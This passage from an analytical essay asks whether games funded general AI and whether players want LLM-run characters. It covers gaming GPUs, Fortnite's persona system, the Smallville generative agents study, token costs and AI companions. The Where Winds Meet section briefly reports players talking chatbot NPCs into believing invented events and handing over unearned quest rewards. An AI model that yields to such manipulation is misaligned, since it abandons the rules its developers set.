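- **miHoYo**, the studio behind *Genshin Impact*, was an early investor in MiniMax, a Chinese laboratory that builds general-purpose models. MiniMax also earned much of its early revenue from Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters, though investors covered most of its costs.
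- **Medal** gave General Intuition its data. If OpenAI's bid is a fair price, the data was worth about three quarters as much as all the cash the company has raised. But Medal hosts clips and doesn't make games, and data is not quite funding.
- **Gabe Newell**, the head of the games company Valve, donated to OpenAI in 2018. This was a personal gift of an undisclosed amount.

Microsoft owns Xbox, but few people would say that its 2019 investment in OpenAI made the forecast come true, except in a very literal sense, because the money and the motive came from software and cloud computing. Players' spending on graphics cards doesn't count either, because the forecast was about funding for research projects, and that spending paid for a tool that AI researchers later used.

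Tencent is the strongest case. It is normally considered a games company, and its models and investments are large enough to have contributed to progress, so by that definition the forecast has already come true. A stricter definition would require a company to earn most of its income from games. A judge would then have to decide whether miHoYo supplied a "nontrivial portion" of MiniMax's money, and the forecast would remain open until October 2030. The forecaster was probably right under the literal definition, but the participant who agreed but didn't expect games to outspend the other major sources described the outcome better.

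### What if there had been no gaming hardware?

The best argument that general AI would have come much later without games is that players paid for the chips. Designing a new graphics chip costs so much that a company must sell millions to recover the money. Neural networks had few commercial uses in 2005, so AI researchers could not have supported such a business. Players supported it every year, whether or not anyone believed in AI. By 2012, two students could buy the hardware they needed to train their neural network for about $1,000, and their success persuaded richer organisations to invest. *The Hidden partner* (Benghozi and Simon, 2026) argues more broadly that games and AI developed together, with games supplying demand for graphics chips, simulated worlds and data about how people behave. However, it relies on historical and industry sources, and we can't infer from games having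 helped how long AI would have taken without them.

One argument that the delay would have been short is that companies have trained large neural networks without graphics cards. In 2012, a few months before AlexNet, Google trained one on 16,000 ordinary processor cores, and it learned to detect cats in pictures from YouTube. Google also began using its own AI chips in 2015 and trains Gemini on later versions. Scientists, engineers and film studios wanted parallel computing too, so there would have been a smaller market for parallel chips even without games.

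A rough calculation shows how long the delay might have been. Suppose graphics cards do the same work *k* times as cheaply as ordinary processors, and the price of computing halves every two years. Ordinary processors then reach the same price after 2 × log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) years. Estimates of *k* from the time vary widely. Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported in 2009 that a graphics card could train some networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. In 2010, Intel researchers responded to such claims by comparing the two kinds of chip on a range of other calculations. They found an average advantage of only 2.5 times once programmers had made good use of both, though Intel had a commercial interest in ordinary processors. If speed is a fair guide to price, the delay is 2.6 years on Intel's figure and 12.3 years on the Stanford one.

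The longer figure is probably too high, because a rich company could have spent more instead of waiting, as Google did with its 16,000 cores. But in 2013, a group from Stanford and Nvidia used three machines with graphics cards to train a network of similar size to Google's, which had used about 1,000 machines. Without cheap cards, fewer people could have tried such experiments, and those who did would have needed an employer's permission to spend a lot of money on an unfashionable idea. A delay of several years without the cards seems more likely than no delay or a delay of several decades.

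A long delay would support (b), though only in a loose form, since players would have paid for the equipment and not the research. A short delay would weaken (b) but not affect (c), because DeepMind could have tested its agents on Atari games with any sort of chip. Neither would support (a), the claim that the characters themselves would grow into general AI. Players bought those cards for sharper shadows and more realistic water, and studios chose to spend money on improving these instead of making characters smarter. Without the cards, studios would have had a few more years to improve their characters before language models overtook them, but a smaller games market to fund the work.

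## Do players now want characters run by general models?

A studio that wants its shopkeeper to answer any question can now start with a language model instead of funding a series of half-finished versions. We can therefore observe the demand that earlier writers had to guess at. But the evidence is hard to interpret, because players may avoid these characters because they object to how companies train AI, or play a game that has them because they like its combat.

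### How a model runs a character

*Fortnite*, Epic Games' online shooter, lets people build and publish small games of their own, which Epic calls islands. Since July 2026, these have been able to include characters run by a language model. Going by Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview* and Epic Games' *Drive Gameplay with Structured Output*, a shopkeeper on an island would work roughly like this:

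1. The developer describes the shopkeeper in ordinary English, including who he is, what he knows and how he talks.
2. During play, the game adds facts about the current situation, such as that the player has 40 coins and the shop has one sword left.
3. The player speaks into a microphone. The model receives this along with the description, the facts and the conversation so far.
4. The model writes a reply, and another program turns it into speech.
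5. The model also fills in a form that the developer has designed. This one might have a yes-or-no field for whether the shopkeeper agrees to sell and a number for the price.
6. Ordinary game code reads the form. If the shopkeeper has agreed to 35 coins, the code checks that the player can pay, takes the coins and hands over the sword.

The form limits what the shopkeeper can do, but not what he can say. If he promises the player his horse and the form has no field for horses, nothing happens. If the developer forgets to set a minimum price, a persuasive player may get the sword for one coin. So even a shopkeeper running on a very general model can change the game only in ways that a menu could.

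His memory is also short, because *Fortnite* clears the conversation after each round. A developer can give him any number of facts, but a long list may slow his replies.

### The town of Smallville

Researchers had already built characters with much better memories. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to run 25 characters in Smallville, a simulated town inspired by *The Sims*. Each character began with a one-paragraph description. One, John Lin, was a pharmacy shopkeeper who loved his family and liked to discuss local politics with a colleague.

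The program recorded everything John experienced as a list of short sentences. This list soon became too long to give to the model, so the program scored each memory in three ways and picked those with the highest totals:

- **Recency** fell by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program had last retrieved the memory.
- **Importance** was the model's own rating from 1 to 10. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush on a date.
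- **Relevance** measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation.

The program rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that John has only three memories and somebody asks him who is running for mayor. With made-up scores, the result might be:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restocked a shelf an hour ago | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
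| Heard yesterday that Sam is running for mayor | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Saw his son win a music prize last month | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The memory about Sam comes first, so the model can answer the question.

Two or three times a day, the program also had each character reflect. It showed the model the character's 100 latest memories, asked which big questions those memories could answer, and stored the conclusions as new memories. This helped a student called Klaus choose someone to spend an hour with. He picked Maria, who shared his interest in research, whereas without reflection he had picked Wolfgang, the neighbour he met most often but barely talked to.

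Characters also needed plans. When the model chose Klaus's actions one at a time, he ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. The program therefore had the model outline the whole day, then divide it into hours, and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At each moment, the program gave the model a description of what the character could perceive, and the model chose whether to continue with the plan or react. If John saw his son walking in the garden, for example, he might stop to ask him about his music, and the program would then revise the rest of John's plan.

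Park and colleagues tested the characters by interviewing them. A hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were, comparing the full system with cut-down versions and with ordinary online workers playing the same characters. The full system scored highest, at 29.9. It scored 26.9 without reflection and 25.6 without reflection or planning. The human answers scored 23.0, and a version with no access to its memories scored 21.2. Professional game writers might have done better than the online workers.

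The researchers also gave one character, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two days, the news spread to 12 others, and five of them came. Of the other seven, three said they were too busy, and four had sounded interested but never planned to go. Getting five guests to the right café at the right time without a script is impressive, and it required the kind of social reasoning that the disguise plot on LessWrong would need.

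The characters also made odd mistakes. Some walked into closed shops or an occupied bathroom. One said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*. They were also too agreeable. Isabella accepted so many suggestions for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, that she began to say she was interested in literature.

In Smallville, a language model ran characters for two simulated days, and people paid to judge them found them believable. The study did not test whether anybody would buy a game with such characters. The simulation took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars. Even at $2,000, that would be $40 per character for each simulated day.

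### Darth Vader and the expectant guard

Epic's talking Darth Vader reached a much larger public in May 2025. Epic Games (2025) ran him on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and used AI to recreate the voice of the late James Earl Jones, with his family's support. Fox News' *Epic Games debuts voice-interactive Darth Vader* reported that players could ask him questions or get strategy advice. Insider Gaming's *Fortnite Has Added Darth Vader AI to the Game* reported that he could join and leave a player's squad.

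GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* reported that, after players got Vader to swear, Epic said it had released a fix within 30 minutes. Epic had a harder problem with the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which filed an unfair labour practice charge. Youtini's *Fortnite Lets Darth Vader Talk to You with AI* quotes the union's complaint that Epic had replaced human performers without notice or bargaining.

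*Where Winds Meet*, a free martial arts game from the Chinese company NetEase, has many more of these characters. Players can talk to them by text or voice in optional side encounters, with goals such as cheering someone up or persuading them to drink less. Success fills a friendship meter and can earn a small gift, according to All Things How.

Many players preferred to see what they could get away with. One convinced a guard that the player's character was pregnant with his child, demanded child support and then told him the child had died. Park and colleagues had warned that a carefully planned conversation might convince a character of an event that never happened. GosuGamers' *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards* reported that other players talked characters into handing over quest rewards they had not earned.

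Critics disagreed about whether this made the game better. De Meo, in *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game's Best Feature*, found the interactions hilarious. PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts* complained that the chatbots had overshadowed the combat. Both reactions suggest that players noticed the characters, but they don't show that the characters brought in money.

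The game itself was popular. Its international version reached 15 million players within a month (TechNode, *NetEase's Where Winds Meet reaches 15 million global players within first month*, 2025), and The World of Chinese reports that 88% of the game's Steam reviews were positive. These figures show that chatbots don't necessarily drive players away, but not that anyone came for them, since the game also offered a huge world to explore and was free to try. KrASIA's *Where Winds Meet* still raises doubts about the game's long-term revenue.

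NetEase also kept the chatbots away from the main plot. GamingBolt's *What's the Deal With Where Winds Meet's NPC Chatbots?* notes that they don't replace major characters or affect the game's lore. This avoids the old problem of half-finished characters, but it also leaves untested whether players want such characters at the centre of a story.

### Newer experiments

Epic has gone further by letting other people build talking characters. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) gives the example of a guard who opens the city gates to players who have reached a high enough level and convince him they are worthy. Developers could publish islands with these characters from July 30, and Epic added ready-made personalities for 36 *Fortnite* characters (Epic Games, *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30*, 2026). This time, Epic used the voices of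 actors who had agreed to their use.

Epic Games' *41.30 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes* says the company tells each developer what percentage of players talked to a character at least once and how often those players did so. The same figures for *Fortnite* as a whole would be some of the best evidence of demand. Data on whether the players who talked also came back more often would be even more useful.

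KRAFTON, the Korean company behind the shooter *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, publicly tested a talking teammate, PUBG Ally, for two weeks in June 2026. The program turns the player's speech into text and combines it with a written description of the match. A small language model then decides what Ally should say and do, such as sharing equipment or helping in a fight. *'I look forward to the comedy that this feature will produce'* (Allan, 2026) found many players sceptical, but it came out on the day the test began, so it mostly recorded expectations.

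In one study, the University of Bristol and the developer Meaning Machine had 68 people play *Dead Meat*, a murder mystery in which the player can ask AI-powered suspects anything. According to PC Gamer's *Company that makes generative AI-powered NPCs reports that 95% of players enjoy*, 95% enjoyed the game and 75% felt able to express themselves or make meaningful choices. But each person played for only 20 minutes, the developer helped run the study, and people who dislike AI on principle may not have volunteered. The study is decent evidence that questioning a suspect freely can be fun for that long, but weak evidence that players would pay for it.

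### What an hour of conversation costs

A studio pays for a scripted line once, but it pays for a rented model every time a player talks. The cost depends on the number of tokens the model reads and writes.

Suppose that a player has 60 exchanges an hour with characters. For each, the model reads 4,000 tokens of description, facts, memories and earlier conversation, and writes 100. Prices vary widely, so assume that a small model costs $0.25 per million tokens read and $1.50 per million written. One exchange then costs:

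4,000 × $0.25/1,000,000 + 100 × $1.50/1,000,000 = $0.00115

An hour costs about 7 cents. If the studio sells its game for $60 and the online shop keeps 30%, the studio receives $42 to cover everything, including the conversations:

| Hours of conversation | Small model | Model that costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.69 | $13.80 |
| 100 | $6.90 | $138 |
| 1,000 | $69 | $1,380 |

The studio can afford to run the small model for most players, but the most devoted ones could cost it more than they paid. Voices would raise the cost, while discounts for text the model has already processed would lower it. Even the small model would cost a free game about $1 million if 15 million players each talked for one hour.

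Most of the cost in this example comes from the text the model reads. If the studio doubles that text so that the shopkeeper can remember more, each exchange costs 87% more. This is awkward for the incremental path, because a studio that sells a game once has to keep paying for a cleverer shopkeeper for as long as people talk to him.

Small developers have already run into this problem. According to Lantz in *Why No AI Games?*, AI bills at launch nearly bankrupted the developer of *Death by AI*, a party game in which a model decides whether players survive. Max Battcher, a reader of Spectre Collie's *The Only Way To Win*, looked at many games that use generative AI and found that most allowed only about 15 minutes of free play a day.

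A studio can avoid the bills by running the model on the player's own machine. KRAFTON does this with PUBG Ally, whose model has about 2 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, according to NVIDIA. At 16 bits each, these take up about 4 gigabytes of memory, or 1 gigabyte if the developer compresses them to 4 bits. A gaming PC can hold this, but the model has to share the machine with the graphics.

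Another company, Studio Atelico, offers developers software for running characters in this way. Creative Bloq's *New AI game engine wants NPCs to remember what you did* describes its demonstration, in which a player makes an offer for a sword. The shopkeeper remembers that the player offered more the day before and raises his price, though a programmer could get the same result by storing one number.

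Small models also answer faster. Computer Weekly's *In video games of the future, your AI teammates will actually listen* (2026) reports that characters in Ubisoft's early experiments took more than three seconds to reply. One of the company's engineers said that players wouldn't perceive a character that slow as intelligent, even if it did the right thing. Such a delay is long in a gunfight, so a studio may do better with a less capable model that responds at once.

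Running models locally therefore deals with the objection about costs, but it doesn't help the incremental path. It gives studios a reason to look for the smallest model that players will accept. Cheaper computing will let studios use better models over time, but AI companies will already have built those models for other customers.

### Players who dislike generative AI

Frank Lantz, a game designer who has built prototypes with language models, wonders why the models have not led to any groundbreaking games. He blames cost and a nearly unanimous feeling among players that generative AI does not belong in games. He calls this taboo "non-negotiable", at least for now.

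Many people who make games dislike generative AI too. Creative Bloq reports that in the Game Developers Conference's 2026 industry survey, 52% of respondents thought it was harming the industry, up from 30% a year earlier. A later report from the conference found that more than half still held a negative view, although 40% of developers used the technology, according to Lane (2026), in *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report*.

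Lantz probably overstates the taboo, since millions of people played *Where Winds Meet*. Players may tolerate a chatbot when it is optional and the game is free, even if they say they don't want one. People who post about games online may also differ greatly from people who just play them.

The hostility is also poor evidence about demand for smarter characters. Much of it concerns lost jobs and the use of artists' work without permission. Somebody who refuses to talk to an AI shopkeeper for these reasons might love an equally clever one that raised neither concern. If so, hostility explains why language models have been slow to spread in games, but it doesn't show that players are happy with menus.

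### Is talking to a character fun?

Lantz doesn't think cost and hostility would stop a truly compelling game. He had expected the strangeness of language models to lead to new kinds of play, but several years of experiments changed his mind. Simple things can be fun ("A stick is fun. A ball is fun," he writes), and games get their surprises from simple rules that interact in complicated ways. A language model starts out complicated, so the player has no simple rules to learn and exploit. Lantz compares models to people, who can be fascinating without being fun in themselves, which is why people invented games.

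In a game where fire burns wood, a player may work out that a torch will open a locked wooden door, and can then try the same idea on a bridge. If the player has to persuade a guard to open the door instead, an argument that works today may fail tomorrow for no clear reason, so the player can't build on what they have learned in the same way.

This is a good argument against making conversation the whole game, but a weaker one against clever characters. Other people become fun when a game gives them roles, secrets and something to win. In the party game *Werewolf*, for example, players try to work out who among them is lying. A model could play one of these roles in a story, and the disguise plot has clear goals that a player could plan around. *Suck Up!*, where players are vampires who try to talk their way into people's homes, is already fairly close to this. Lantz is unimpressed, because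 he thinks language models are bad at funny improvisation.

He also notices that few older games had interesting AI as their main attraction. He can think of *The Sims*, *F.E.A.R.*, *Black & White* and a handful of others, and feels there ought to be more. This matters more for the incremental path than his complaint about language models does, because the developers of those games didn't have to pay for tokens or face a backlash against generative AI. It suggests demand may have been limited all along, though it could also mean that good characters were hard to make.

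Chuck Jordan, on his blog Spectre Collie, goes further than Lantz and argues that smarter models make duller characters. He says early models were funny because they said strange things, and developers have removed most of the strangeness. He also says that a character who exists to give directions becomes less useful if he can talk endlessly, and that a background character needs only a few well-written lines. The second point is persuasive, because a player who has long conversations with every minor character may never reach the game's goal. But a studio can instruct a capable model to be brief or eccentric, so intelligence doesn't have to make a character dull.

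Lantz's readers offered some better counterexamples. Several mentioned *Infinite Craft*, a browser game in which players combine words such as "water" and "fire" and a language model decides what they make. It has a simple rule and an enormous number of results, so it seems to meet Lantz's standard, though he says trying it didn't change his mind much. It has no characters, which suggests that the best games built on language models may have little to do with smarter NPCs.

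Another reader thought Lantz was looking in the wrong place, because people already play by asking ChatGPT silly questions or having it run private role-playing games, which don't appear in lists of new games. If that is right, Lantz has underestimated the demand. But the players' money then goes to AI companies rather than game studios, and those companies had already built the model for other reasons.

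### How fast can studios change?

Togelius thinks the industry would need at least ten years, and probably 20, to absorb the AI that already exists, according to NYU Tandon. He sounds more optimistic in NYU Tandon's *From Turing's chess to neural game engines*, which says he expects conversational characters and other new techniques to transform games within five years. Both could be true, since a few studios might change what players expect long before most of the industry learns to use the technology well.

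Wharton's *Beyond Copy and Paste* (2026), which draws on 20 interviews, supports the idea that AI adoption is uneven across the industry. Every studio in the sample had adopted some AI, and some had rebuilt their work around it, but many had not. Epic is moving much faster than Togelius's ten-year timescale. A director on one of its games told staff "No more hand-written code", according to GamesRadar+'s *Epic Games undergoes "huge pivot" for "maximum AI acceleration"*.

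That change is in how Epic makes games, though, and faster production does not by itself make characters smarter. A studio can use AI to write all its code for a shopkeeper who still repeats three lines. Even so, slow adoption is a fair reason not to judge players' demand too early.

### Characters as company

The evidence of demand is better outside games. Kommers and Holtzman (2026), in *AI as Entertainment*, argue that AI researchers have paid too much attention to work and too little to fun. They cite an estimate that Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, had 20 to 28 million monthly users in 2025. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that year, 73% had used AI companions and about half used them regularly. The most common reason, given by 30%, was entertainment.

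Kommers and Holtzman expect entertainment to become a main source of income for AI companies, because selling tools for work may not earn back what the companies have invested. They cite OpenAI's video app Sora and its deal with Disney as early signs. OpenAI has since dropped video generation, which counts against their forecast, at least for that company. They may still be right that many people want AI characters.

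Guy Best Friend, one of the popular characters on Character.AI, has 95 million interactions. His description, "overprotective, sarcastic, funny, deep voice, TALL", mentions no skills. Another popular character, Stella, is an assistant who responds with sarcasm when anyone asks her to do something, and she has 73 million interactions. Both need a model that can hold a conversation, but users seem to choose them for their personalities.

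Companions do need some intelligence. People who want company want a character who remembers their name and understands their jokes, so they create demand for better memory and language. This could make characters far more capable than a shopkeeper with a menu. It is less clear why these people would pay for a character who could also do scientific research, or even prepare a tax return.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, some users were distraught, and one called its replacement, GPT-5.2, "abusive". PC Gamer's *Judging by the GPT-4o situation, game developers will have a big problem* compares this with the anger of Replika users in 2023, after the company stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. The GPT-4o protesters wanted the older, less capable model back because they were attached to it. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of its users still chose GPT-4o each day, but most people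 weren't using ChatGPT as a companion.

Game studios can't easily sell this kind of attachment, especially to children. Epic forbids developers from creating characters that act as romantic partners, and Epic Games' *LLM Conversations* says that parents must give permission before a child can talk to the characters. These rules are sensible, but they keep *Fortnite* out of part of the market where demand seems strongest.

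Attachment could also work against the incremental path, which depends on players welcoming a smarter character in each sequel. A player who has spent 200 hours with a shopkeeper and told him about a divorce may not want the studio to replace him with a smarter one.
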